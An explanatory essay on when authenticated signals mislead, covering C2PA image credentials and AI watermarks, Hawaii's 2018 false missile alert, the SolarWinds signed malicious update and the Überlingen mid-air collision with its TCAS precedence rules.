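On 25 August 2026, almost a year after the suspension, Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more, Nikon Imaging Cloud will be enhanced* (2026) reported that the service was still disabled. Nikon then released firmware 2.01 for the Z6III in October. The changes listed in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Z6III firmware update version 2.01 released* (2026) include new lens settings and a fix for overexposed pictures, but nothing about C2PA or the signing flaw. Keeping the service off is safe, but news photographers who use these cameras go without a feature Nikon built largely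 for them.

Version 2.3 of the standard, published in January 2026, and the Pixel 10 Pro both adopted some of the suggestions from Golaszewski and colleagues. According to the researchers, version 2.4 in April dealt with none of their remaining concerns. They still want changes, including mandatory revocation checks.

As of December 2026, Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* offers a check that the camera captured a real, three-dimensional subject and not a flat screen, such as a television. This is useful, but it can't detect a staged scene, and the firmware still has to be tested to see whether it signs only what the camera captured. Heise online suggests that the companies behind C2PA test one another's new firmware for such flaws, even if that delays a launch. This is a good proposal, because a single photographer found the Nikon flaw within about a week of release.

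### A valid record with an implausible picture

Most people would reject the pug image at a glance, whatever its credential, but a program that checks only the signature would accept it. A plausible forgery, such as an image of a flooded street in a town that stayed dry, is more dangerous because neither an editor nor the program would catch it.

*Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) points out that valid credentials can document how a file was produced but don't verify that the event took place. An implausible picture should therefore prompt more checks, even if its record is good. The editor can look up whether the certificate is still valid, ask the photographer for other frames, and look for a second witness. Implausibility doesn't prove forgery, though, since a dust storm can turn a street orange.

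### No record with a genuine picture

Far more often, a picture has no record at all. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, checks images from websites for C2PA records. By July 2026 it had found them in 15 of 6,845 sampled images, or 0.22%, according to its *C2PA content credentials*. Four of the 15 came from IPTC's own site. One had changed after signing, probably because a delivery network recompressed it, and another had an expired certificate. The signers were OpenAI, IPTC, Adobe and Canva, none of them a camera maker.

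Many records also never reach the viewer, because screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads remove them, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* explains. As an optional backup, C2PA lets a repository keep a copy of the record, which software can find through an invisible watermark or a fingerprint of the picture's appearance. A fingerprint may match a picture that is only similar, so C2PA recommends that a person review records found by fingerprint.

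As with Britain's digital traffic orders, a missing record is weak evidence while so few records exist. Suppose an editor thinks there is a 10% chance that a picture is fake and, generously, that no fake ever has a record. If 0.22% of genuine pictures have one, a missing record raises the chance of a fake from 10% to 10.02%. If 95% of genuine pictures still had their records when they reached the viewer, a missing record would raise it to 69%.

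### A record that disagrees with a watermark

Some AI image generators add an invisible watermark to the pixels. Unlike a C2PA record, it usually survives a screenshot, but it contains much less information. A picture can have a watermark that marks it as AI-generated and a valid record that describes only ordinary editing. Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) studied this conflict in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*. The conflict can arise because the C2PA standard doesn't require a signer to disclose that AI made a picture, and because tools check the record and the watermark separately.

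| Valid record | AI watermark | What a viewer can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Nothing about the origin |
| No | Yes | Probably AI-generated, history unknown |
| Yes | No | The record is the only evidence |
| Yes, discloses AI | Yes | AI-generated, and the two sources agree |
| Yes, doesn't mention AI | Yes | The sources conflict |

The researchers gave the same AI-generated picture to the public Content Credentials Verify tool with different records. The tool displayed the picture as AI-generated when the record was accurate, but as edited by a human when the record left out the AI. The watermark was present both times, but the tool doesn't check for watermarks. It warned that it didn't recognise the issuer of the researchers' certificate, which was not on the trust list.

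They then tested a simple remedy: checking both the record and the watermark and comparing the results. They made 500 AI images and prepared each in seven ways, some with false records and some after compression, cropping or a simulated screenshot. The joint check classified all 3,500 versions correctly, including the 2,000 with a false record. The watermark was a pattern of 256 bits, and the check counted it as present if at least 75% of them matched. Even the most degraded image matched on 90%, while images without the watermark matched on about 50%, the rate expected by chance.

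That is a strong result for one watermark under the researchers' control. The test included no real photographs, but false alarms on them should be rare because a 75% match on 256 bits is very unlikely to occur by chance. More seriously, determined attackers can remove some watermarks. The joint check then fails too, because there is no watermark left to contradict the false record.

Always trusting the watermark over the Content Credentials would also be a mistake. Nemecek and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers transplanted watermarks from one image to another, so someone could use a transplanted watermark to discredit a genuine photograph. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) has a better rule, which is to treat a disagreement between the watermark and the credentials as a concrete reason to investigate. A platform could at least display both findings side by side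 during the investigation.

### The laws as of December 2026

Under new laws in Europe and California, many more AI-generated pictures will carry marks. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires clear labels on deepfakes and AI-generated text about matters of public interest. These duties have applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). BriefTea's *EU forces AI firms to label synthetic content from today*, a short news item, gives 2 December as the start of the duty to mark AI output, so part of Article 50 may have begun later than the rest.

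The voluntary code of practice describes how companies can meet the duties. It asks AI providers for both digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark. According to IPTC (2026), only C2PA currently fits the code's description of signed metadata. More pictures will therefore have two marks that a viewer can compare, which makes the joint check more useful.

The first phase of California's AI Transparency Act took effect at almost the same time (Maxwell, 2026, *California, European Union Enact Laws Requiring Embedded Data on AI-Generated Images*). The law initially covered only AI systems with more than a million monthly users, but within weeks a bill enacted on 30 September removed that threshold with immediate effect, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). A 2025 amendment had already added requirements for large online platforms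 and for makers of cameras and other capture devices.

Labelling AI output is a fairly safe use of the technology. A missing label leaves viewers no worse off than before, as long as they don't take its absence as proof that a picture is real. It isn't proof, because a forger can choose a tool that adds no mark. A survey from before these laws applied, cited by Nemecek and colleagues, found adequate watermarking in only 38% of AI image generators.

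Using a credential to prove a photograph genuine is riskier, because a false credential can mislead a court or newsroom that would otherwise be careful. Golaszewski and colleagues advise against relying on C2PA yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. For cameras, that advice is sound at least until verification tools check for revoked certificates by default. Lawmakers who want camera makers to sign pictures should require the platforms that display the credentials to make that check.

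## False commands through authenticated channels: Hawaii's missile alert and the SolarWinds update

On 13 January 2018, the Hawaii state agency that issues missile warnings sent a false phone alert about an incoming ballistic missile. People had at most 15 minutes to act, whereas an editor who doubts a signed photograph can hold it until the morning. In 2020, SolarWinds sent thousands of organisations an update to its network software that had a valid signature but contained harmful code. In both cases, the recipients' equipment correctly identified the issuer, then carried out a command that the issuer should never have sent.

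### How a drill became a live alert

The Hawaii Emergency Management Agency had been preparing for a North Korean missile since April 2017. If the US military's Pacific Command detected a launch, it would phone the agency's warning centre, and an officer there would alert the public. Staff rehearsed this with a mock phone call and a test message that stopped at the alert gateway at FEMA, the federal emergency agency. *False Ballistic Missile Alert Investigation for January 13, 2018* (Oliveira, 2018), the state's internal inquiry, counted 26 successful rehearsals.

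The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasting and phone networks, also investigated. Wiley (2018), in *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii*, presented its first findings:

1. The night shift's supervisor decided to run an unannounced drill at the 8 a.m. change of shift, a time when staff would find it hard to respond well.
2. The day shift's supervisor misunderstood which shift was taking part, and so wasn't there to supervise.
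3. At 8:05 the night supervisor phoned the day shift's officers, pretending to be Pacific Command, and played a recording. It began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise", but the middle came from the script for a real alert and included "this is not a drill".
4. The officer at the alert terminal chose the live missile alert from a menu that listed live and test messages together.
5. The software asked, "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?", the same question it asked before a test. The officer clicked yes.

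The other officers who heard the recording recognised it as a drill. The officer at the terminal refused to speak to the FCC, but had written in a statement that they heard "this is not a drill", missed the word "exercise" and believed the attack was real. Wiley reserved judgement on this account, but the FCC accepted it in its final report. *Public Health Emergency Risk Communication and Social Media Reactions* (Murthy, Krishna and colleagues, 2019) quotes the passage. According to Oliveira, colleagues said the same officer had confused drills with real events at least twice before.

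The remedy depends on whether the officer made a slip or held a false belief. Oliveira recommended a prompt that names the action, so that the officer would have to confirm sending a real-world missile alert. That would stop someone who had picked the wrong menu item, but an officer who believed a missile was coming would have clicked yes again.

### An entitled sender and a working channel

State law made the agency's warning centre responsible for warning officials and, "when directed", the general public. *All-Hazards Preparedness Improvement Action Plan and Report* (Hara, 2018) describes the common belief that warning the public was mainly the governor's job as a misconception. The officer who sent the alert was on duty and had valid login details. Some shifts required two people for a missile alert, but others didn't, and the software let one person send it. The officer lacked only a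 real direction to warn the public, because the call from Pacific Command was simulated. A phone company or radio station could not have discovered this from the alert.

*Hawaii False Missile Alert* (McGinnis, 2018), the FCC's testimony to a Senate committee, says that the phone carriers and most broadcasters relayed the alert within seconds. The system gives them no discretion to question an alert, and one broadcaster said in TV Tech's *Missile Launch False Alarm Reveals Warning System Flaws* that "you have to take the alert at face value". A few stations failed to relay it because they hadn't set their equipment to forward such messages automatically, and the FCC understood that they would now do so. That change will spread the next false alert a little further, but the old setting would also have blocked a real one.

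It is hard for a station to verify a missile alert before relaying it. In WGBH's *Who Should Warn the Public of Nuclear War* (2018), an alerting official named Sanchez wonders whom he could call at the Defense Department with 18 minutes left, and expects that "something's gone boom" before he gets an answer. Calls from every station would also jam the lines. Any check on whether the missile existed therefore had to happen before the agency sent the alert.

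### Why the correction took 38 minutes

Wiley's timeline shows that the agency knew about the mistake almost at once. (Oliveira's times differ by a minute or two in places.)

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:07 | The officer sends the alert |
| 8:08 | The officer's own phone sounds, and the centre learns that the alert is live |
| 8:09 | The agency's director tells the governor that it is false |
| 8:12 | The agency cancels further transmission |
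| 8:20 | The agency posts on Facebook and Twitter that there is no threat |
| 8:24 | The governor, who hadn't known his Twitter password, shares the post |
| 8:27 | Staff discuss sending a correction through the alert system |
| 8:30 | They call FEMA |
| 8:31 | A manager logs in to write the correction |
| 8:45 | The correction reaches phones, radio and television |

The cancellation at 8:12 stopped equipment from relaying the alert to phones that hadn't yet received it. It couldn't remove the alert from screens already showing it, and it didn't send anyone a new message. To send one, staff needed wording, a suitable event code (the label that identifies the kind of emergency) and someone who knew they were allowed to send it, and the agency had prepared none of these.

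Staff also wrongly believed that they had to consult FEMA before using an event code. Oliveira lists this among the causes of the delay, and The Christian Science Monitor's *Missile attack false alarm in Hawaii raises question* emphasises that officials didn't need the approval. But the timeline suggests that the belief directly added only a few minutes. Staff took 20 minutes to start discussing a correction, 4 more for that discussion and the call, in which everyone agreed within 45 seconds, and another 14 to write and send a few short sentences. The belief may have discouraged someone from starting sooner, but most of the delay came from having nothing ready to send.

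The omission was also avoidable, since the agency's planning branch had already pointed out that the missile checklist needed an all-clear message. Oliveira concludes that the delay would not have happened if the agency had developed one in the previous two months. The checklist also lacked a call to the agency's press officer. Calls from the public swamped the agency's phone lines. Staff had access to a priority calling service for emergencies, but none reported using it, according to the FCC's final report, quoted in NPSTC's *FCC Releases Final Report on False Hawaii Missile Alert* (2018).

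A correction needs authority at least as much as an alert does. If someone sent a false all-clear during a real attack, people would leave their shelters just before the missile landed. That harm is enormous, so people are right to want strong evidence for an all-clear, and a social media post is fairly weak evidence. UC Irvine's *Tweets show lingering fear after Hawaii’s false missile alert* reports that 35,000 users passed on the corrective tweets, but some people didn't know whether to believe them. The FCC recommended that agencies send a correction over the same systems as the false alert, which would give both messages the same standing. To do that quickly, an agency has to decide on the wording and the sender beforehand.

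### Looking for confirmation

Many recipients tried to verify the alert, which the stations couldn't do. Murthy and colleagues at the CDC, the federal public health agency, analysed 14,530 original tweets from that morning, including 5,880 from the 38 minutes before the correction. Attempts to validate the alert were one of four main themes in those 5,880 tweets. People asked whether the threat was real and why it wasn't on the news.

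*Death was not in the agenda for the day* (DeYoung, Sutton and colleagues, 2019) surveyed people about what they did after the alert. According to the University of Georgia's *Don't panic*, most respondents didn't take shelter immediately. They checked news sites and social media, contacted others and watched what people around them were doing. UDaily's *False-alarm lessons* reports that an interviewer who arrived two days after the alert heard more about confusion than panic, and that some of the people she met had never believed the warning.

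These studies show that people looked for confirmation, but not what share of Hawaii's population did. DeYoung and colleagues recruited volunteers through social media and email, which probably brought in more people who turn to social media in an emergency. The CDC studied tweets, but people rushing to shelter may not have tweeted, and its search terms didn't limit the tweets to people in Hawaii.

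People had little reliable evidence around them to check the alert against. One resident told Hawaiʻi Public Radio (2018) that he laughed at the people panicking, because no sirens had gone off. He was right that no missile was coming, but the sirens were a weak test. The state's stayed silent while some military bases sounded theirs, according to Hawaii Department of Defense's *FAQs Related to the Ballistic Missile False Alert* (2018). If the bases were reacting to the same alert, their sirens repeated the original mistake but sounded like independent confirmation to people nearby.

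Suppose a resident thinks there is a 50% chance that the alert is real, and expects to hear a siren in 90% of real attacks and 20% of false alarms. Hearing no siren lowers the chance to about 11% (0.05 ÷ 0.45). But if ignoring a real alert does 99 times as much harm as sheltering during a false alarm, the resident should still take cover, because the chance is above the 1% threshold for obeying. The Hawaii Department of Defense likewise calls the sirens only "an indicator" and advises waiting for an official announcement.

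Looking at the sky wouldn't have helped, because a missile ten minutes away isn't visible. The state put the warning time at no more than 12 to 15 minutes, so anyone who spent ten of them searching for confirmation would have had at most five left. The latest likely time of impact was about 8:22, and from then on, the fact that nothing had happened was good evidence of a false alarm. The agency's first public posts came only two minutes before that time, and the official correction came 23 minutes after it.

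DeYoung suggests sending each warning over more channels, because people want several cues before they believe it. This should make people act faster on a real alert. But if one officer's click sets off every channel, the extra cues make a false alert more convincing too.

The false alarm also had effects after the correction. UC Irvine's study of 1.2 million tweets found that some people's anxiety stayed high for at least two days. DeYoung notes that false alarms generally don't lead people to ignore later warnings, although her respondents expected to trust future tsunami warnings more than future missile warnings.

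### Reforms and the American system in 2026

Within days, Hawaii required two officers, each with their own credentials, to sign in and validate every alert and test. The agency also wrote templates for correcting a false alert, required advance notice to supervisors before drills, and asked its software supplier to clearly separate test messages from live ones. The state suspended missile drills. The FCC's final report recommended similar measures to agencies across the country, along with limits on who may change a drill's script.

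In November, an inspector general's review of FEMA, DHS OIG's *FEMA’s Oversight of the Integrated Public Alert & Warning System (IPAWS)* (2018), recommended, among other things, that FEMA require software suppliers to train the agencies that use their products. The recommendation was sensible, since Hawaii's staff had received only basic instruction on a program their agency adopted in mid-December 2017. But the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *New missile alert report urges FEMA to make changes* (2018) reports a senator's observation that the problems the review found hadn't caused the false alert.

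Recent federal work has focused on outsiders who might hijack the system. According to *FCC Adopts New Cybersecurity Requirements for Alerting Systems* (Winslow, 2026), on 25 June 2026 the FCC required broadcasters and other participants in the Emergency Alert System to use strong passwords, test and install security patches promptly, and protect their equipment with a firewall or similar barrier. It also proposed that they authenticate every alert before transmitting it. These measures make it harder for an impostor to send an alert, but they would not have stopped Hawaii's false alert in 2018, which came through an authenticated channel.

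Another proposal in the same package would give each alert a universal identification number, mainly to block duplicates. The number might also help with corrections, because a retraction could cite the exact alert it withdraws.

FEMA scheduled a nationwide test of the Emergency Alert System for 17 November 2026, the first since 2023 (Langan, 2026, *Nationwide Emergency Alert System Test Set for November*). Law360's *Trump Signs Law Updating Wireless Emergency Alert System* reports that a new law adds satellite networks to the phone alert system. Wider reach helps in a real emergency, and it also makes the decision to send an alert more important.

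### SolarWinds: a valid signature on altered software

A software update is a command to a computer to replace part of its programs. The computer typically checks the supplier's signature and, if it is valid, installs the update. Few owners can inspect an update's contents, so they rely on the supplier to know what it has signed.

SolarWinds sold Orion, a program that many organisations, including US federal agencies, used to monitor and manage their networks. Intruders gained access to the company's process for building it. GAO's *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022) identifies the intruders as Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service. In a December 2020 alert, CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, explained that the harmful code was in the software before SolarWinds signed it with its genuine certificate. The signature was therefore valid when customers'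 computers checked it.

SolarWinds estimated that nearly 18,000 customers could have received the update and that the intruders then broke into fewer than 100 of them, according to Industrial Cyber's *GAO scrutinizes federal responses to SolarWinds, Microsoft Exchange cybersecurity incidents*. Nine federal agencies were among the victims. The other customers couldn't know they had been spared without an investigation, so the false command was expensive even where the intruders didn't exploit it.

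The harmful updates went out from March 2020, but nobody publicly reported them until December. The signature played no part in the discovery. FireEye, a security company that used Orion, eventually traced a break-in to its own network back to the update. Its chief executive, Kevin Mandia, later said an early clue was that an employee's account had two phones registered to it. Staff called the employee and learned that the second phone belonged to someone else.

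CISA ordered federal agencies to disconnect the affected versions on 13 December. Like Hawaii's cancellation at 8:12, the order prevented further harm through the update but couldn't reverse what had already happened. Intruders who had used the update to get in might have found other ways to stay. House Oversight Committee Democrats (2022) complained that the government was still removing them six months after the discovery. More than a year after the discovery, SC Media reported that the government still couldn't say conclusively that the affected networks were safe. Revoking the signing certificate can't reverse earlier harm either and, as with Nikon's photographs, helps only where someone checks for the revocation.

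### Checks before signing, and after

Stronger signatures would not have helped in either case, because the alert did come from Hawaii's agency and the update did come from SolarWinds. Hawaii's officer was entitled to send alerts but made a mistake, while nobody with authority at SolarWinds chose to issue harmful code. Recipients couldn't tell either situation from normal operation, but the difference between the two affects which other checks would have worked.

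Requiring a second person's approval would very probably have stopped the Hawaii alert. McGinnis points out that the officer was the only one who thought the threat was real, so a colleague asked to sign off would have refused. The colleague had heard the same call and could have answered in seconds, an acceptable delay even with a missile on the way. At SolarWinds, a second manager reviewing the same finished update would probably have approved it too, because it appeared to be the company's own work.

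SolarWinds needed a second way to check its software. Intruders inserted the harmful code while the company was turning source code into a finished program, so even a careful review of the source could have missed it. A company can instead build the program twice from the same source, on separate systems under separate control, and compare the results before signing. If intruders have altered only one build, the two will differ. SolarWinds later adopted parallel builds of this kind. The comparison fails if intruders control both systems or have changed the source itself, but it forces anyone tampering with the build process to alter both builds in the same way.

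Pacific Command knew that there had been no launch, so it could have supplied independent evidence in Hawaii. If the agency had called it back on a known number before sending the alert, it would have discovered the drill. The same check would expose a hoaxer imitating the military. The call might take a minute, and the line might be busy in a real attack, so the agency would need a rule for what to do if nobody answered. It would also need a rule for an unexpected answer, because a second authority can give a contrary order, as happened with two aircraft over Überlingen in 2002.

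After an update is installed, independent observation means watching what the computers do. FireEye's staff did this when they questioned the second phone. Orion was a network monitoring tool, so organisations that relied on it alone would have been using the altered software to check its own effects.

A delay would have helped in Hawaii only if someone could have used it to catch the mistake. The centre learned of its mistake when a phone sounded about a minute after the alert went out. If the system had sent the alert to the centre's own phones first and held the public version for 60 seconds, staff might have stopped it. In a real attack, that minute would have used up about 7 or 8% of the public's 12 to 15 minutes of warning. A second officer's approval is quicker, so a fixed delay is better suited to slower dangers, such as a tsunami that is still hours away.

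A short delay in installing the SolarWinds update would have achieved almost nothing. A customer who waited a month before installing the March update would still have installed it about eight months before anyone reported the attack. Waiting also leaves computers exposed to the flaws that most updates repair, which is why the FCC now wants broadcasters to install patches promptly. In its rule, the FCC also tells them to test each patch first. A test might reveal a patch that breaks the equipment, but the SolarWinds update worked normally in thousands of networks for months.

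## Conflicting orders in the air: the Überlingen collision

A crew can receive two sensible orders that contradict each other, whereas Hawaii's missile alert and the SolarWinds update were mistakes from the start. On the night of 1 July 2002, an air traffic controller told the crew of a Russian airliner over southern Germany to descend, while TCAS, the collision-avoidance system on board, advised them to climb. They descended, and so did the crew of a second aircraft, who were following their own TCAS. The two aircraft collided near Überlingen, killing all 71 people on board.

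Most of what follows comes from *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation bureau. The bureau found no technical fault in either aircraft and no sign that either TCAS had malfunctioned.

### The last 50 seconds

A Tupolev Tu-154M was flying from Moscow to Barcelona with 69 people on board, and a Boeing 757 freighter was flying from Bergamo to Brussels with two pilots. Both were at 36,000 feet and approaching each other at right angles. A control centre in Zurich was responsible for both.

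| Time (UTC) | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 21:34:49 | The controller begins an instruction to descend to 35,000 feet | |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS advises a climb as the crew starts to descend | TCAS advises a descent, and the crew complies |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats the instruction, and the crew acknowledges it | |
| 21:35:10 | | TCAS advises a faster descent |
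| 21:35:19 | | The crew reports the TCAS descent by radio |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS advises a faster climb | |
| 21:35:32 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

The Tupolev's crew noticed the contradiction. A copilot with no duties on that flight pointed out that TCAS was advising a climb. The pilot in command replied, "He is guiding us down", meaning the controller. The copilot questioned this, but the controller's second call ended the discussion and, in BFU's view, confirmed the pilots' decision to descend. BFU assumes that the crew would have followed TCAS if the controller hadn't spoken first.

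The controller had official authority, and crews must in principle obey his instructions. But he acted late and with partial knowledge. He was working alone at two workstations, on two radio frequencies, while his colleague rested, a practice that management had tolerated for years. Maintenance work had removed the visual conflict warning from his screen and cut the direct phone lines. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger and tried to phone him eleven times while he was occupied with a delayed Airbus. His employer, Skyguide, later accepted that it hadn't run its controller training and safety management properly, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*.

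The controller also gave the Tupolev's crew false information, placing the Boeing to their right when it was on their left and giving its altitude as 36,000 feet when it had already descended to about 35,600. His radar picture refreshed only every 12 seconds. But his instruction to descend would have prevented the collision if TCAS hadn't also directed the Boeing to descend.

### How TCAS chooses a direction

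TCAS doesn't rely on the controller or on any equipment on the ground. It works with transponders, the radio devices that aircraft carry to answer such queries:

1. TCAS sends out a radio query, and the transponders of nearby aircraft reply with their altitude.
2. It calculates each aircraft's distance from the time the reply takes and its direction from a directional antenna.
3. Every second, it recalculates how long remains until the closest approach. At high altitude, it issues a traffic advisory, which only alerts the crew, when 48 seconds remain.
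4. If the danger persists at 35 seconds, it issues a resolution advisory, which directs the crew to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed. The two aircraft's systems coordinate by radio, so that if one advises a climb, the other advises a descent.
5. The pilot disconnects the autopilot and begins the manoeuvre within 5 seconds, normally at 1,500 feet per minute.

When the resolution advisories came, the aircraft were 7.11 nautical miles apart and closing at about 710 knots. They collided 36 seconds later.

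The Boeing was reporting an altitude 25 to 50 feet below the Tupolev's, so TCAS sent the Boeing down and the Tupolev up to keep their paths from crossing. The controller ordered the Tupolev to descend, which was also a sensible choice because its flight data already showed a descent to 35,000 feet later in its route.

### Four combinations

The controller gave the Boeing no new instruction, so following him meant staying level. Each crew could follow either the controller or TCAS:

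| Tupolev follows | Boeing follows | Result |
|---|---|---|
| TCAS, climbs | TCAS, descends | Safe separation |
| Controller, descends | Controller, stays level | No collision |
| Controller, descends | TCAS, descends | The actual collision |
| TCAS, climbs | Controller, stays level | Probably no collision, though BFU doesn't assess this case |

EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, produced the first result in simulations that assumed both crews respond accurately. The second is BFU's own conclusion, and the altitudes support it. The Tupolev had descended about 1,100 feet by the collision, so it would have passed well below a Boeing that had stayed level. In the last case, a Tupolev that began climbing after 5 seconds would have had 31 seconds left, enough to gain up to about 775 feet at 1,500 feet per minute.

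A mixture of rules is therefore not always fatal, but it is dangerous when the controller sends one aircraft in the same direction as TCAS sends the other. A crew cannot reliably tell in time whether that is happening.

In a simple model, this risk depends on the share of crews that follow TCAS. Suppose each crew follows TCAS with probability *q* and otherwise follows the controller. The controller instructs one aircraft of each pair, and half the time the instruction contradicts that aircraft's TCAS. The dangerous combination then occurs with probability ½ × *q* × (1 − *q*). This is zero if all crews follow the controller or all follow TCAS, but 12.5% if half follow each. At 90% compliance with TCAS, it is still 4.5%. Persuading more crews to follow TCAS can therefore increase the risk before reducing it.

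Even a rule that contradicted TCAS would have kept the aircraft apart if both crews had followed it. Under Russia's published rules for aircraft on collision courses at the same altitude, a pilot who sees the other aircraft on the left must descend, and one who sees it on the right must climb. The Tupolev would have descended and the Boeing would have climbed. But those rules didn't apply over Germany, and the BFU concluded that neither crew could have judged the other aircraft's path by eye at night in time to avoid a collision.

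This shows that crews need a common rule, but not which one. The case for TCAS is that it measures the other aircraft's distance directly and updates every second. SKYbrary's *ACAS*, a guide for controllers on an aviation safety website, gives the accuracy of this data as the main reason TCAS takes precedence. TCAS also works when the controller hasn't noticed the conflict, as nearly happened over Überlingen. On the roads, an officer at the scene outranks the lights for a similar reason, although giving TCAS precedence puts a machine above an official.

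### What the manuals said before the collision

The rules in force in 2002 didn't settle which order pilots should follow. ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, left pilots free to use their "best judgement and full authority" to resolve a traffic conflict. It warned against manoeuvring opposite to a resolution advisory, but placed the warning in a volume of mainly technical specifications, where BFU thought it didn't belong.

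The Tupolev's manual was contradictory. It described looking out and correctly following the controller's instructions as the most important means of avoiding a collision, and TCAS as an additional instrument, but it also prohibited manoeuvres contrary to a TCAS advisory. The manufacturer's guide described TCAS as a "backup" to air traffic control, which a pilot could take to mean that the controller came first.

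In October 1998, Europe's Joint Aviation Authorities published clear guidance telling pilots to follow the resolution advisory if it conflicted with a controller's instruction. But the guidance had no legal force for these flights because the countries where the aircraft were registered weren't members.

The pilots also lacked practice. The Tupolev's pilots had studied TCAS but had never trained with it in a simulator, and Russia didn't require TCAS on domestic flights. The Boeing's pilots had trained in a simulator, but not for an advisory that contradicted the controller.

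### The near miss over Japan

Seventeen months earlier, on 31 January 2001, two Japan Airlines aircraft had nearly collided in the same way. A controller's error put a Boeing 747 and a DC-10 in conflict, and TCAS advised the 747 to climb and the DC-10 to descend. The 747 continued the descent the controller had cleared, while the DC-10 followed TCAS and also descended (Fullbrook, 2002).

Fullbrook puts the distance between the two aircraft at 10 metres, though other accounts give a larger figure. SKYbrary's *B747/DC10, Japan Airlines, Suruga Bay Japan, 2001* (2022) credits the 747 crew's avoiding action with preventing a collision, but the manoeuvre also injured 100 people on board. The Japanese investigators asked for TCAS to take precedence over controllers, but their report came out in July 2002, days after the Überlingen collision.

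EUROCONTROL had also seen the danger. It was preparing a bulletin on poor responses to TCAS when the aircraft collided. In the first incident the bulletin describes, a controller gave an instruction opposite to the resolution advisory (Law, 2002, *ACAS Bulletin 1*).

### The explicit rule

In October 2002, BFU asked ICAO to require pilots to follow resolution advisories whether a contrary instruction came before, during or after them. The "before" case mattered most for the Tupolev, whose crew had already begun to obey the controller. ICAO amended its rules in November 2003, according to FindZebra's *2001 Japan Airlines Mid-Air Incident*. In May 2004, BFU still wanted clearer wording, including a ban on maintaining a climb or descent in the wrong direction. Without that ban, a crew already descending might have argued that it had made no new manoeuvre.

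The UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, the current British text, requires pilots to follow an advisory from ACAS, the general name for systems such as TCAS, "even if there is a conflict" with a controller's instruction. They must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction to the advisory. They must change their path no more than necessary, tell the controller as soon as their workload allows, and return to the controller's instructions afterwards. Once a pilot reports an advisory, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports "clear of conflict".

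The collision-avoidance system takes precedence only once it issues a resolution advisory. Drozdowski emphasises in *ACAS Bulletin 19* that the controller's clearance has priority until then. The bulletin includes the case of a crew that stopped a descent because of a traffic advisory alone.

### Why the controller didn't know

TCAS equipment already included an automatic link for sending resolution advisories to controllers, but in 2002 the link hadn't been put into service. The BFU doesn't explain why. Controllers depended on pilots to report advisories by radio, and the Zurich controller didn't hear the Boeing crew's report.

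The report came 23 seconds after the advisory. The copilot had been away from his seat, so the captain was flying alone, and then the controller's exchange with the Tupolev occupied the frequency. Both pilots began speaking at once, which made the first words unintelligible. The rest coincided with a call from the Airbus on the controller's other frequency. By then, the controller had seen the Tupolev start to descend and had turned away, believing he had solved the problem.

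An automatic link might have stopped him from repeating his instruction, but only if the advisory had reached his screen within 7 seconds. His radar picture refreshed every 12 seconds, so the advisory could easily have arrived too late. BFU recommended that ICAO develop such links and that the Swiss refresh their radar pictures at least every 8 seconds. Drozdowski still warns that controllers may not know about an advisory until the pilot reports it.

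### Compliance, reversals and automation

A precedence rule protects people only if crews follow it correctly. Five of the seven incidents in Law's bulletin involved an inadequate response, but Law chose them to teach pilots, so they don't show how often crews comply. Airlines can measure that from flight recordings, and IATA's *Performance Assessment of Pilot Compliance with Traffic Collision Avoidance System Advisories* gives guidance on doing so.

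Some pilots have tried to follow a TCAS advisory and done the opposite. The advisory "adjust vertical speed, adjust" always required a slower climb or descent, but its wording didn't make that clear. EUROCONTROL's *TCAS II version 7.1* (2012) reports numerous cases in which pilots increased their vertical speed instead and only chance prevented accidents. Version 7.1 of the system replaced the phrase with "level off, level off".

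The same version changed how TCAS reverses its advice when a crew doesn't comply. The version on both aircraft at Überlingen could already do this, but only if the aircraft had moved more than 100 feet apart vertically in the new direction. The Tupolev and the Boeing descended together with a smaller gap, so TCAS didn't reverse its advice. EUROCONTROL's simulations showed that a modification developed before the accident would have changed the Boeing's advice from descend to climb while the Tupolev continued down, separating them if the Boeing's crew had complied.

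Reversal logic therefore makes the mixture of rules less dangerous, but it took years to become compulsory. The EU regulation on collision avoidance, cited in SKYbrary's *TCAS II version 7.1*, dates from December 2011. According to EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025), version 7.1 and the newer ACAS Xa/Xo are now the only collision avoidance systems mandated in Europe.

IATA and EUROCONTROL's *Performance assessment of pilot compliance to TCAS using FDM* advises pilots to disengage the autopilot and fly the advisory themselves. Airbus has since developed an autopilot mode that flies it automatically. The mode should reduce late responses and manoeuvres in the wrong direction, and make arguments like the one in the Tupolev's cockpit less likely, but it would follow a false advisory as promptly as a correct one.

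### Exceptions and false alerts

Warnings of terrain, a stall or windshear take priority over TCAS advisories, and the BFU's proposed rule let pilots disregard an advisory that would endanger the aircraft. Before the collision, some manuals also let pilots disregard an advisory if they had positively identified the other aircraft and were certain that no manoeuvre was necessary. That exception is risky at night, because pilots may misjudge the other aircraft's path or be looking at the wrong aircraft.

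TCAS can also be wrong. It takes the other aircraft's altitude from that aircraft's transponder, and the reply has no digital signature. If the altitude is incorrect, TCAS may advise a manoeuvre for a conflict that doesn't exist, or fail to detect a real one.

Obeying a false advisory usually does little harm. The standard response is gentle, and climbing or descending at 1,500 feet per minute for thirty seconds moves an aircraft 750 feet. But aircraft at neighbouring levels may be only 1,000 feet apart, so the manoeuvre could leave 250 feet of vertical separation from a third aircraft. Even so, a crew should obey an advisory that may well be false, because ignoring a genuine one can do far more harm.

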